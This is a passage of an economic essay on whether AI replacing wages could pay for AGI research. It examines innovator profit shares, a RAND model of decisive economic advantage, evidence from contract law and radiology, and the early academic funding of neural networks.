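In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus used data on American business from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit to society from their innovations. He estimated that they captured about 7% at first and that their extra profits then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up.

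Those two figures roughly reproduce the 2.2%. Suppose an innovation brings the same benefit every year indefinitely, and money a year from now is worth 10% less than money today. If the innovator's profit shrinks by a fifth each year, its total value today is about a third of what it would be without the shrinkage, and a third of 7% is 2.3%.

In the illustrative sum, suppliers keep 30% of 20%, or 6% of the wages saved, which is close to the share that Nordhaus found at the start of an innovation's life. With his lifetime figure of 2.2%, the $3 trillion in savings yields a profit of about $66 billion a year instead of $180 billion. (The match with the 11% margin is a coincidence.)

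A profit of $66 billion a year is still a large reward, though the whole industry would have to share it. At the same 10% discount rate, it would be worth about $660 billion if it lasted indefinitely. By the investor's condition, a one-in-ten chance of that would justify spending $66 billion, or about $25 billion if the profits were ten years away. Both sums are more than the $10 billion that OpenAI once expected AGI to cost, but far less than a trillion dollars a year. Investors who spend at that rate must expect AI to automate far more than 5% of wages, or expect to keep much more of the savings than innovators usually have.

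Nordhaus's figure may not apply to AI, because it is an average that includes many innovations whose makers hardly tried to charge for them, and some companies capture a far larger share of the value they create. The wages an employer saves also don't equal the benefit to society. If a replaced worker finds an equally productive job, the economy gains the output of that job, minus the cost of running the AI. If they find no work, the employer's saving is largely the worker's loss. Epoch AI's GATE model includes both extremes, one in which displaced workers move smoothly to other tasks and one in which they never work again.

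Wages would also respond to automation. No employer will pay more for an AI system than for a person who does the same work, so if automation lowered translators' pay, for example, it would also lower the most that a supplier could charge for AI translation. The $60 trillion is what people earn now, while they face little competition from machines.

### Whether a lead could last

Defenders of the wage-bill argument can reply that AGI may be an exception. The innovators Nordhaus studied lost their profits because rivals caught up. If the leader in AI used its systems to improve those same systems faster than rivals could copy them, it could keep its price far above its costs. In the illustrative calculation, a supplier that charged 50 cents for each dollar of wages saved would make more than $1 trillion a year.

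In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) examined when an early lead would grow in this way. The report defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead that widens the income gap until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. The model has two competing economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and their hardware. Better AI is easier to put to use, use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income buys more hardware. Meanwhile, ideas spread to the follower, which also builds its own hardware.

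Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and widely varying assumptions. The leader's advantage tended to fade in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment responded. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires growing about 26 percentage points faster each year. In the remaining runs the gap widened slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

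These shares depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew each assumption at random, with every value equally likely, so they should not be read as probabilities. The assumption that determines whether better AI speeds up its own improvement ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero means that it does. So about five-eighths of the runs assumed self-improving AI from the start, and these accounted for 96% of the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap. A reader who doubts that AI will improve itself in this way should expect far fewer extreme outcomes. Only 80 of the 2,024 extreme runs came from a slower process in which income paid for hardware and the hardware brought in more income, which is closer to how a successful laboratory might pull ahead today.

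The model also describes countries or blocs and does not estimate any company's profit. One country could pull far ahead of another while its own laboratories competed their profits away. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, in which case income that now goes to workers would go to whoever supplies the AI. This is the strongest form of the wage-bill argument, but he leaves open who the supplier would be.

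So far, laboratories have not kept their leads for long. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to stronger competition from OpenAI, whose newest model had impressed users. Anthropic's revenue still rose 45% in three months, but it is hard to overcharge customers who respond so quickly to a better rival.

### Exposed tasks and automated jobs

The 5% in the illustrative sum stands for work that employers have stopped paying people to do. Many of the figures in circulation measure exposure, a much looser category in which a person still does the task, only faster. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for it without loss of quality. They estimated that about 80% of American workers were in jobs where at least a tenth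 of the tasks were exposed, and about 19% were in jobs where at least half were.

Even large time savings may not eliminate a job. Suppose ten people in a department spend 40% of their hours on tasks that an AI system does well, and checking its work takes a quarter of the time saved. The department gains 30% of its hours, enough to do without three people. To save their wages, the employer has to divide the remaining work among seven, which may be impossible if each person covers a different client, shift or legal responsibility. In an office with one employee, the same software saves no wages. The record in contract law and radiology, covered in the next section, depends heavily on such details.

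Automation is also profitable only if it costs less than the wages it saves. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and colleagues compared the cost of building and running computer vision systems with the wages they would save on tasks they could do. Tasks accounting for only 23% of those wages were worth automating at the time. Daron Acemoglu, whom Potlogea and Ho cite as a sceptic, used that result in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took about 20% of tasks in the American economy, weighted by value, as exposed to AI, and multiplied this by 23% to estimate that AI would profitably affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years. He put the average saving in labour costs on those tasks at 27%.

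His 4.6% is close to the 5% in the illustrative sum, but the sum assumes that all of the wages disappear. Applying his figures to the whole world, which is a stretch, gives a saving of about $750 billion instead of $3 trillion. Suppliers who kept 6% of that would earn about $45 billion a year. These estimates are probably too low for the coming decade, because they rely on the abilities and costs of AI in about 2023, and both have improved a great deal since.

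GATE's results need the same care, because the model counts a task as automated once AI can do it. Potlogea and Ho found that growth could exceed 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of tasks. Many economists expect the tasks that still need people to hold back growth, and the simulations suggested that this effect was weaker than GATE's developers had thought. But the model leaves out the time companies take to adopt a technology and the robots that physical work would need. Potlogea and Ho considered its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

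Labour market evidence from 2026 does not show AI replacing workers on a large scale. Lennon (2026) reports an ILO projection that world unemployment will stay at about 4.9% this year, or 186 million people, though the ILO warned that AI could make it harder for young people to find work. However, the unemployment rate could easily miss gradual automation. If employers automated 5% of the wage bill over ten years, that would be half a percent a year, which ordinary hiring and quitting could hide.

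Anthropic's sales are a more direct measure of the market's progress. Its annualized third-quarter revenue is about $67 billion, or 0.17% of the $40 trillion in its filing. Some of that revenue pays for tools that help people who keep their jobs, so the amount that has replaced wages must be smaller. To reach the $600 billion in the example, the industry would need about nine times Anthropic's current sales, all of it replacing wages.

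## Contract law and radiology as tests

People who expect AI to take over professional work often name contract law and radiology first. Contract lawyers work mostly with text and radiologists mostly with digital images, both of which computers handle well. These professionals are also expensive to hire, so if employers will pay to replace any professionals with AI, they should be among them.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 860,000 jobs for lawyers in 2024 and put their median pay at about $151,000. Their total pay was therefore around $130 billion, and probably more, because the best-paid lawyers pull the average above the median. The bureau does not separate contract work from litigation, tax or family law. If contracts took up a fifth of lawyers' time, which is a guess, they would earn about $26 billion a year for contract work.

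Radiology is smaller. In 2023 the Neiman Health Policy Institute counted about 37,500 radiologists enrolled in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, gives their average salary as $571,000 in 2025. Multiplying the two gives a wage bill of about $21 billion for everything radiologists do, not only reading scans.

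### Reviewing contracts

Contract lawyers review documents that someone else wrote, draft new ones, negotiate changes with the other side, and advise clients on whether to sign. Most of the evidence is about review and drafting, which depend mainly on the contract's text. Negotiation and advice depend more on what the client wants and can afford, which the contract may not mention.

The best-known test of contract review dates from 2018, when LawGeex, a company that sold contract-review software, compared its program with 20 experienced American lawyers. Both the program and the lawyers looked for legal problems in five non-disclosure agreements, which are contracts that bind people to keep information secret. According to AALS's *Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals*, the agreements had 153 paragraphs in all, and neither the lawyers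 nor the program had seen them before. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* reports that senior academic lawyers wrote the model answers.

| | LawGeex program | Lawyers (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 85% |
| Time for all five agreements | 26 seconds | 92 minutes |

"Accuracy" here has a special meaning. Prism Legal points out that the figure is an F-measure, which combines recall (the share of real problems that the reviewer found) with precision (the share of flagged problems that were real):

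F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer who found 90% of the problems and was right about 98% of the ones they flagged would score 94%. A reviewer who found 98% and was right about 90% would get the same score, but a client would much prefer the second reviewer, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed clause can lead to a lawsuit.

Accounts of the test also disagree about whether the best lawyers beat the program. AALS and TOP500's *AI Proves to Be the Best Legal Mind for Contract Reviews* report that the top lawyer matched it at 94%, while Legal Futures reports that the best lawyers beat it. Either way, the program's clear advantage was speed. The test also favored the program, because LawGeex designed it and had trained the program on thousands of non-disclosure agreements. The program's score doesn't show how it would have handled a merger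 agreement.

Martin (2025), in *When asking “What if AGI…?” is essential planning for lawyers*, uses $500 an hour as an example of a lawyer's rate. At that rate, the 92 minutes cost about $770, or $153 an agreement. If the software company charged a fifth of that, it would earn about $31 an agreement and need to review more than 30 million a year to reach $1 billion in revenue. Reviewing agreements could support a good small business, but not a frontier laboratory.

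The *Vals Legal AI Report*, published by the evaluation company Vals AI in February 2025, was a harder test of review. It compared several commercial legal tools with lawyers. The tools did better than the lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about them. At redlining, which means marking proposed changes on a contract, the lawyers scored about 80% and the best tool 65%. A lawyer might expect to do better at this task because it requires a view of what the client should accept. Models have improved a lot since the report, so the gap has probably narrowed.

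### Drafting and legal analysis

Randomised trials are better evidence than vendor tests, because chance decides who gets the AI. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first such trial on legal analysis. Law students did realistic assignments with or without GPT-4, and graders marked them without knowing which students had used it. GPT-4 improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly, and the weakest students gained most. But it saved a lot of time, especially in contract drafting, where students needed about a third less.

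The next trial, by Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota, Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI and their colleagues, used newer tools (*AI-Powered Lawyering*, 2025). They tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up relevant sources and bases its answers on them. The trial included 127 students from two law schools (LawNext, *Another New Study of Legal AI*, 2025). Each student did six assignments, two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, and the researchers randomised which tool went with which assignment (Michigan Law, 2025).

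Students produced better work with AI on four of the six assignments. Productivity rose on five of them, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent. Students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analysis, but their work included some facts or cases that the model had made up (hallucinations). Students who used Vincent made about as many of these mistakes as students without AI.

Schwarcz and other researchers followed this with a trial of about 100 second- and third-year students at Minnesota. One group did most of the work without AI, while the other used it at key stages, such as combining source materials and revising a memo, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The worry was that students who relied on AI would understand the law less well. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI raised overall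 performance by nearly 60%, and that Schwarcz credited part of the gain to a better grasp of the legal framework.

The gains in quality have therefore grown with each generation of models, from slight to substantial in about two years. But Schwarcz co-wrote all three studies, so independent replication would help. The participants were also students working on short assignments with no client. In every case a person used the AI and remained responsible for the result, so the trials support a forecast that law firms will buy AI tools but don't test whether a firm could do without the lawyer.

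OpenAI's o1-preview, which was not built for law, did about as well as the specialist product. In radiology, specialised tools have been ahead so far. General models may be able to compete directly in law because so much of the work is reading and writing, which they learn anyway.

### Negotiation and advice

In *Artificial Incompetence?* (2025), Snell gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, thirty standard clauses from a commercial lease and asked how strongly it would advise the tenant to renegotiate each one, from 0 (accept) to 100 (renegotiate). She changed only the type of tenant in the request, which was an individual, a small private company, a large public company or a nonprofit organisation.

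A model's answer can vary from one attempt to the next, so Snell used the probabilities the model assigned to its five most likely answers. For the clause describing the premises, with an individual as client, the model had a 79% chance of answering 25, 11% of answering 50 and 7% of answering 75. Weighting the answers by their probabilities gave a score of about 32. She then subtracted the individual's score for each clause from the other clients' scores.

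| Client, compared with an individual | Average difference | Largest difference on one clause |
|---|---|---|
| Small private company | +4.0 points | +39.3 |
| Large public company | +3.0 points | +22.7 |
| Nonprofit organisation | +3.7 points | +29.4 |

Snell concludes that ChatGPT may discriminate against individuals by advising them to accept terms that it would tell an organisation to fight. The average differences are small. The model mostly answers in steps of 25, so a gap of 3 or 4 points amounts to moving up one step on about one clause in seven. Snell did not test for statistical significance, and the results change from run to run. Some difference may be reasonable, because a large company often has more bargaining power. But a tenant paying for an advocate would probably want the stronger advice.

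The experiment's larger limitation is that it involved no negotiation. The model scored clauses in isolation, with no opponent, no rent and no information about the business, and Snell did not have lawyers do the same task for comparison. Her broader view that AI suits clerical work better than work requiring judgment may be right, but it rests more on her legal arguments than on this experiment. She paid OpenAI $3.81 in fees for the experiment, which hints at how cheap AI advice could be if clients trusted it.

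Snell's legal arguments concern who is responsible for mistakes. A lawyer owes clients competence and confidentiality, and must be able to explain a recommendation, for which "the software suggested it" is not enough. American courts have punished or publicly rebuked several lawyers who cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. A client who relies directly on a chatbot has no lawyer to sue if a contract turns out to be wrong. Law firms' clients are partly paying for that protection, so an AI supplier would have to offer it too or charge less. She thinks in-house lawyers, who handle the same standard contracts repeatedly for one employer, are better placed to use AI than law firms.

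### Who saves money when a lawyer works faster

The way lawyers charge affects who wants the software. Suppose a contract takes ten hours at $500 an hour, and AI saves three of those hours. A firm that bills by the hour now collects $3,500 instead of $5,000 and must also pay for the software. If the firm charges a fixed fee of $5,000, it keeps the fee and can sell the three hours to another client. An in-house legal department pays its lawyers a salary, so it also gains the three hours, and it can send less work to outside firms.

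Martin argues that hourly billing will become unsustainable if AGI can finish in seconds work that clients used to pay $500 an hour for, and that junior lawyers' work, such as document review and first drafts, will disappear first. He offers no data, and his column appeared on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, but his reasoning is sound within its limits. It implies that AI may spread slowly through law at first, because many of the people who decide whether to buy it lose revenue when it works, though clients can force the change by refusing to pay for the hours.

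Investors are already funding AI for legal work. Harvey, a start-up that sells AI tools to law firms and legal departments, announced in August 2025 that its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million. In December 2025 it raised money at a valuation of $8 billion. Both figures come from the company and are unaudited. The revenue is less than a thousandth of what American lawyers earn, even though Harvey also sells in other countries, so investors are counting on growth. Harvey builds on general models from the frontier laboratories, so some of its customers' money goes to those laboratories.

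Around the end of January 2026, Anthropic released legal add-ons for its Claude assistant that could review contracts and sort incoming non-disclosure agreements. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which own major legal databases, each fell by more than a tenth. These one-day falls reflected investors' fears, not lost sales. Investors seem to have expected general AI to replace lawyers' tools well before it replaced lawyers. The falls also concern a different market from the one in the wage-bill argument, since these companies earn their money by selling information and software to lawyers.

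There is little sign yet that lawyers are losing work overall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that lawyers' jobs would grow by about 4% between 2024 and 2034, while jobs for paralegals, who do more of the routine work, would hardly change. But government forecasters tend to be slow to anticipate a new technology. If Martin is right about junior lawyers, firms would first hire fewer graduates, and the effect on total employment would take years to appear.

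### Hinton's forecast

Radiology has a longer record, because someone made a clear prediction and the deadline has passed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most.

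Instead, the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the following decade, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Employers had 7,469 radiology jobs open in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. The average salary was $571,000, 9% higher than a year earlier. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. She puts average income that year at $520,000, which was 48% above 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 36% over the same period, so income rose by about 9% after inflation.

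Hinton has since accepted that he was wrong about the timing. He told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work alongside AI. The Decoder reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses AI to assist its radiologists and employs more of them than it did in 2016.

This is strong evidence against the forecast, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect on radiologists' jobs. Americans are getting older, more of them have health insurance, and a new radiologist needs five or six years of specialist training. Demand can rise faster than hospitals can train people, which raises pay and vacancies whether or not the software is good. Without AI there might have been even more vacancies. A trainee radiologist who wrote an article for The New Republic was still at university when Hinton spoke. If many students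 like him had taken Hinton's advice, the shortage today would be worse.

### What the approved tools do

The software industry responded to the opportunity. By the end of 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medical devices in the United States, had authorised 1,430 devices that use AI, 1,094 of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. RT Medical, a software supplier, counts 1,164 radiology devices out of 1,524 by the end of March 2026. Innolitics, a consultancy, counts another 59 out of 86 in the second quarter.

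Mousa explains that most of these tools look for a single finding in a single type of image, such as a bleed in a head scan. A radiologist who wanted AI help with a whole day's work would have to switch between dozens of programs. About 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together make up a minority of scans. Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Hinton's remarks in 2016, explains in his newsletter that AI has done well where someone has collected many clearly labelled images, and that for many conditions those images do not exist. Gans adds that people still have to know which program to use.

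Tools that do well in tests also tend to do less well in hospitals. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points when a program trained at one hospital reads scans from another, partly because the equipment differs. Of the models authorised in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one. Hardly anyone checks afterwards whether patients benefit. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers could link only 0.3% of the radiology tools, or about three, to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time.

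Money can spread a tool that does not work, as it did with an earlier generation of radiology software. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms (breast X-rays) in 1998, after trials in which it helped radiologists find more cancers. From 2001 Medicare paid about $7 extra for each screening mammogram that a radiologist read with it, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that those that had adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Until Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018, suppliers had a reliable income that depended on the payment rule rather than on the results.

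Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that modern detection tools can also slow radiologists down, because someone has to check whether each alert is true or false (Imaging Technology News, *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026).

Other tools do save time. Rad AI sells software that drafts the concluding section of radiology reports, and the company says it saves close to an hour a shift. At $571,000 a year and about 2,000 working hours, an hour of a radiologist's time costs about $285. Saving one hour on each of 220 shifts would be worth nearly $63,000 a year per radiologist, or $2.4 billion a year across the United States. If Rad AI and its competitors charged a fifth of that, they would share about $470 million a year without needing to replace any radiologists.

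Speed can be valuable in itself. SimonMed (2026), a chain of American imaging centres, reported in November that it took 83.8% less time to report X-rays showing a fracture, down from about two days to under eight hours, after it introduced software that moves likely fractures to the front of the queue. Radiologists still read every scan, but patients with broken bones got their results sooner. The company compared more than 510,000 X-rays from before and after the change, without a control group, so other improvements between 2022 and 2025 may explain part of the fall.

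### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that AI can take over some of a radiologist's reading comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in the Lancet, gives the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two forms of screening. In the standard form, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists accordingly, and marked suspicious areas.

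The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Some of them are cancers that the screening missed. The trial had a non-inferiority design, so the researchers decided in advance how much worse the new method could be and still count as acceptable. They allowed a rate up to 20% higher.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
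|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group's rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20, AI-supported screening passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

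AI-supported screening also found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University. Two radiologists reading 100 mammograms make 200 readings, and a 44% cut leaves 112, so the software must have sent at most about one mammogram in eight to a second reader. Some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing and would never have harmed the patient, a familiar problem with more sensitive screening, but most were small invasive tumours of the kind that screening is meant to catch.

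The 44% saving depends on Swedish practice. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so sending most of them to a single reader would save nothing. An American hospital would save a comparable amount of work only if it let the software clear some scans without anyone reading them, which MASAI did not test. In Sweden the saving helps to relieve a shortage of radiologists. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, said in the announcement of the results, quoted by AJMC, that radiologists could use the time for other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times.

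Swedish cancer charities, regional cancer centres and the government paid for the trial of this software, which can only read mammograms. Suppliers in other countries will now use the resulting evidence to sell their own products.

### Frontier models on scans

A general model that could read any scan would remove the need for dozens of separate tools. In September 2025 researchers at Ashoka University in India tested five leading models on 50 difficult cases and published the results as *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Board-certified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Soon afterwards CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported that Google's new model had scored 51% on the same cases, more than the trainees.

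The laboratory has since released a second version with 200 cases, which asks for a confidence rating as well as a diagnosis and allows the answer "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models scored 758. The two versions are scored differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, the best model went from about a third of the radiologists' score to about three-quarters within roughly a year, and the remaining gap may not last.

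The cases are unusually hard, so they are a poor guide to routine radiology, which includes many normal scans. David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network in New York State, claims that AI reads essentially negative scans of low-risk patients correctly 99.97% of the time, as well as a radiologist does. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes the figure without citing a study. If the figure is right, the most valuable use of AI in radiology may be to clear the easy scans, where a narrow program is probably good enough.

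The models' errors are more worrying than their scores because many of the models give wrong diagnoses with full confidence. A radiologist who is unsure can ask a colleague or order another scan. A hospital can't safely hand work to a system that doesn't flag the cases that need such checks, however high its average score is.

SimonMed is trying a system that covers far more than a single-finding tool and far less than AGI. It took a model trained on more than 5 million pairs of chest X-rays and reports, and trained it further on more than 150,000 scans of its own patients. Afterwards the model found 80.8% of lung nodules, up from 62.6%, with slightly more false alarms. A system like this may be all that a chain of imaging centres needs.

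### Payment, liability and rising demand

Payment rules would be an obstacle to replacing radiologists even if the software were more accurate. Medicare and Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. While that rule stands, a hospital still has to pay a radiologist, and the software can only save some of the radiologist's time.

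The FDA sets a higher standard for tools that work alone than for those that assist a physician. IDx-DR, one of the few programs with permission to work alone, looks for eye damage in people with diabetes. It may examine only adults who have not already been diagnosed with that damage, and it must reject poor-quality photographs. Makers must also seek new approval after retraining an approved model, so hospitals use older technology than laboratories have.

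Malpractice insurers are cautious too, since a faulty program could harm many patients before anyone noticed. Some policies now cover only readings that a physician has approved, and one insurer, Berkley, offers a clause called an "Absolute AI Exclusion". IDx-DR's maker gets around this by promising to cover clinics' losses if its software makes a mistake when used as directed. A supplier that replaces a radiologist therefore also takes on the radiologist's risk of a lawsuit, an expense that a calculation based on wages leaves out.

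Reading scans is also only part of the job. A study of radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and patients, and teaching. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, so the share must be much higher for them.

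The number of scans keeps growing, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, or about 3.2% a year. If AI did all the reading and everything else took as long as before, a radiologist who spends 36% of the time reading could handle about 56% more cases (1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56). At the recent rate, demand would grow by that much in about 14 years. But a remote radiologist who spends 90% of the time reading could handle ten times as many cases, and no plausible growth in demand would keep all remote radiologists in work.

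Reading scans faster may increase demand for them. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans within a year. Doctors ordered more scans, and hospitals did not lay radiologists off. Imaging per insured American patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Economists call this elastic demand, meaning that people buy much more of something when it gets cheaper or quicker. It protects jobs and gives software suppliers a growing market, but it could stop protecting jobs if AI got good enough to do the extra work too.

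### What each profession could pay

The earlier illustration, in which buyers pay suppliers 20% of the wages they save, also gives a rough idea of how much suppliers could earn from each of these two professions if the tasks in question were completely automated.

| | Contract work, United States | Reading scans, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $26 billion (a guess) | $7.7 billion |
| Suppliers' revenue | $5.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
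| Equivalent in Anthropic's compute spending, third quarter of 2026 | About seven weeks | About two weeks |

Other countries would add to both figures, and cheaper services would attract new customers. Even so, neither profession comes close to paying for frontier research by itself. The financial incentive for AGI depends on the combined revenue from many professions, each with its own regulators, insurers and billing customs, which a more intelligent model does not remove.

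Actual spending on radiology AI is smaller still. Mehr News' *پیش بینی آینده رادیولوژیستها باوجود هوش مصنوعی*, a Persian-language article, gives a market estimate of $794 million worldwide in 2025, rising to about $7.2 billion in 2035. It does not name the estimate's source, and such forecasts are often optimistic. Even the 2035 worldwide figure is slightly less than American radiologists now earn for reading scans.

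Radiology has attracted plenty of investment and more than a thousand authorised AI devices, while the number of radiologists has grown. Buyers mostly want help with particular tasks, and narrow tools already provide some of it, so radiology creates a real incentive for AI research but little incentive for AGI research. That could change if a general model learned to read every kind of scan and detect when its readings were unreliable, and if Medicare agreed to pay for its use.

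Contract law is more promising for investors in general systems. The same model that drafts a lease can write a memo or a computer program, so a laboratory can sell to lawyers without building a separate product for every kind of document. The trial of o1-preview suggests that it would lose little by doing so. But a law firm can already get most of that from today's models. To justify paying for AGI, it would need to believe that a more capable system could take over negotiation and advice, and take responsibility for mistakes in that work.

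## The case that research advances without a large reward

People who doubt that AGI research needs a large reward can point out that scientists worked out many of the ideas behind today's models when hardly anyone wanted to buy the results, and that governments and charities paid for much of the work. Researchers also have reasons other than money, and states have built very expensive projects without expecting a profit. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund and had no outside investors until June 2026, seems to support this view, though its recent fundraising makes it a mixed example.

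### Neural networks before the market

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training changes the strength of the connections. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, introduced the public to an early one called the Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise images such as letters. The US Navy paid for much of the research. Networks with one layer of adjustable connections could do little, and nobody had a good way to train deeper ones. By the early 1970s most AI researchers had given up on neural networks.

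Psychologists and other cognitive scientists in San Diego revived the idea in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. Backpropagation compares the network's answer with the correct one and works backwards through the layers, adjusting each connection to reduce the error. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history from the Computer History Museum in California, calls the method foundational to today's deep learning, the training of networks with many layers.

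Geoffrey Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly, he says, because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) offered him a fellowship. CIFAR is a charity funded by governments, foundations, companies and individuals. Canada's public research council for science and engineering also supported him. In 2004 CIFAR began a programme, which Hinton led for ten years, to find out how the brain learns to interpret what it sees and to build machines that learn in a similar way. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) lists among its early members Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton. Press accounts put CIFAR's commitment at about $10 million over ten years, an amount OpenAI spends in less than two hours at the rate of its 2026 compute budget.

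Tomi Poutanen, a former student of Hinton's, told The Logic that Hinton and his students needed 25 years to show that the theory could do something useful. An investor who could earn 15% a year elsewhere would need a payoff of about 33 times the original investment to wait that long (1.15^25 ≈ 32.9). At 5% a year, the payoff would need to be about 3.4 times the investment. Grant-makers can ignore this calculation, but it gives good reason to think that private investors would not have paid for the same work.

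Companies did fund some of this research. LeCun went from Toronto to AT&T's Bell Laboratories, where his networks learned to read handwritten numbers on cheques. AT&T was willing to pay for neural networks for a narrow use, but hardly any company would pay for them as a route to general intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, told Toronto Life that Hinton's group in the early 2000s was ten or so students who felt like outsiders, at a time when grants and industry jobs were scarce.

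### AlexNet

The breakthrough that interested companies also began in universities. In 2006 Fei-Fei Li, who later moved to Stanford, set out to collect photographs for every noun in English. She and her students found the pictures on the internet and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to label them. ImageNet, the resulting collection, had over 15 million images in roughly 22,000 categories. From 2010 researchers held a yearly contest in which programs had to identify photographs from 1,000 of those categories.

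Each program made five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. Progress was slow for two years. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, with Sutskever and Hinton. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, their paper on the network, reports an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

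Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. The cards had sold for about $500 each when they came out, and a training run took five to six days. At the cards' top speed of about 1.6 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second each, that is at most 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 300 million times as much.

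AlexNet had no customers or investors behind it, and it did not depend on one grant. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and others at Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland trained a similar network on graphics chips and won four image-recognition contests that used smaller collections of images. Two academic groups reached nearly the same idea within about a year of each other, so someone else would probably have found it without them.

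### What gamers paid for

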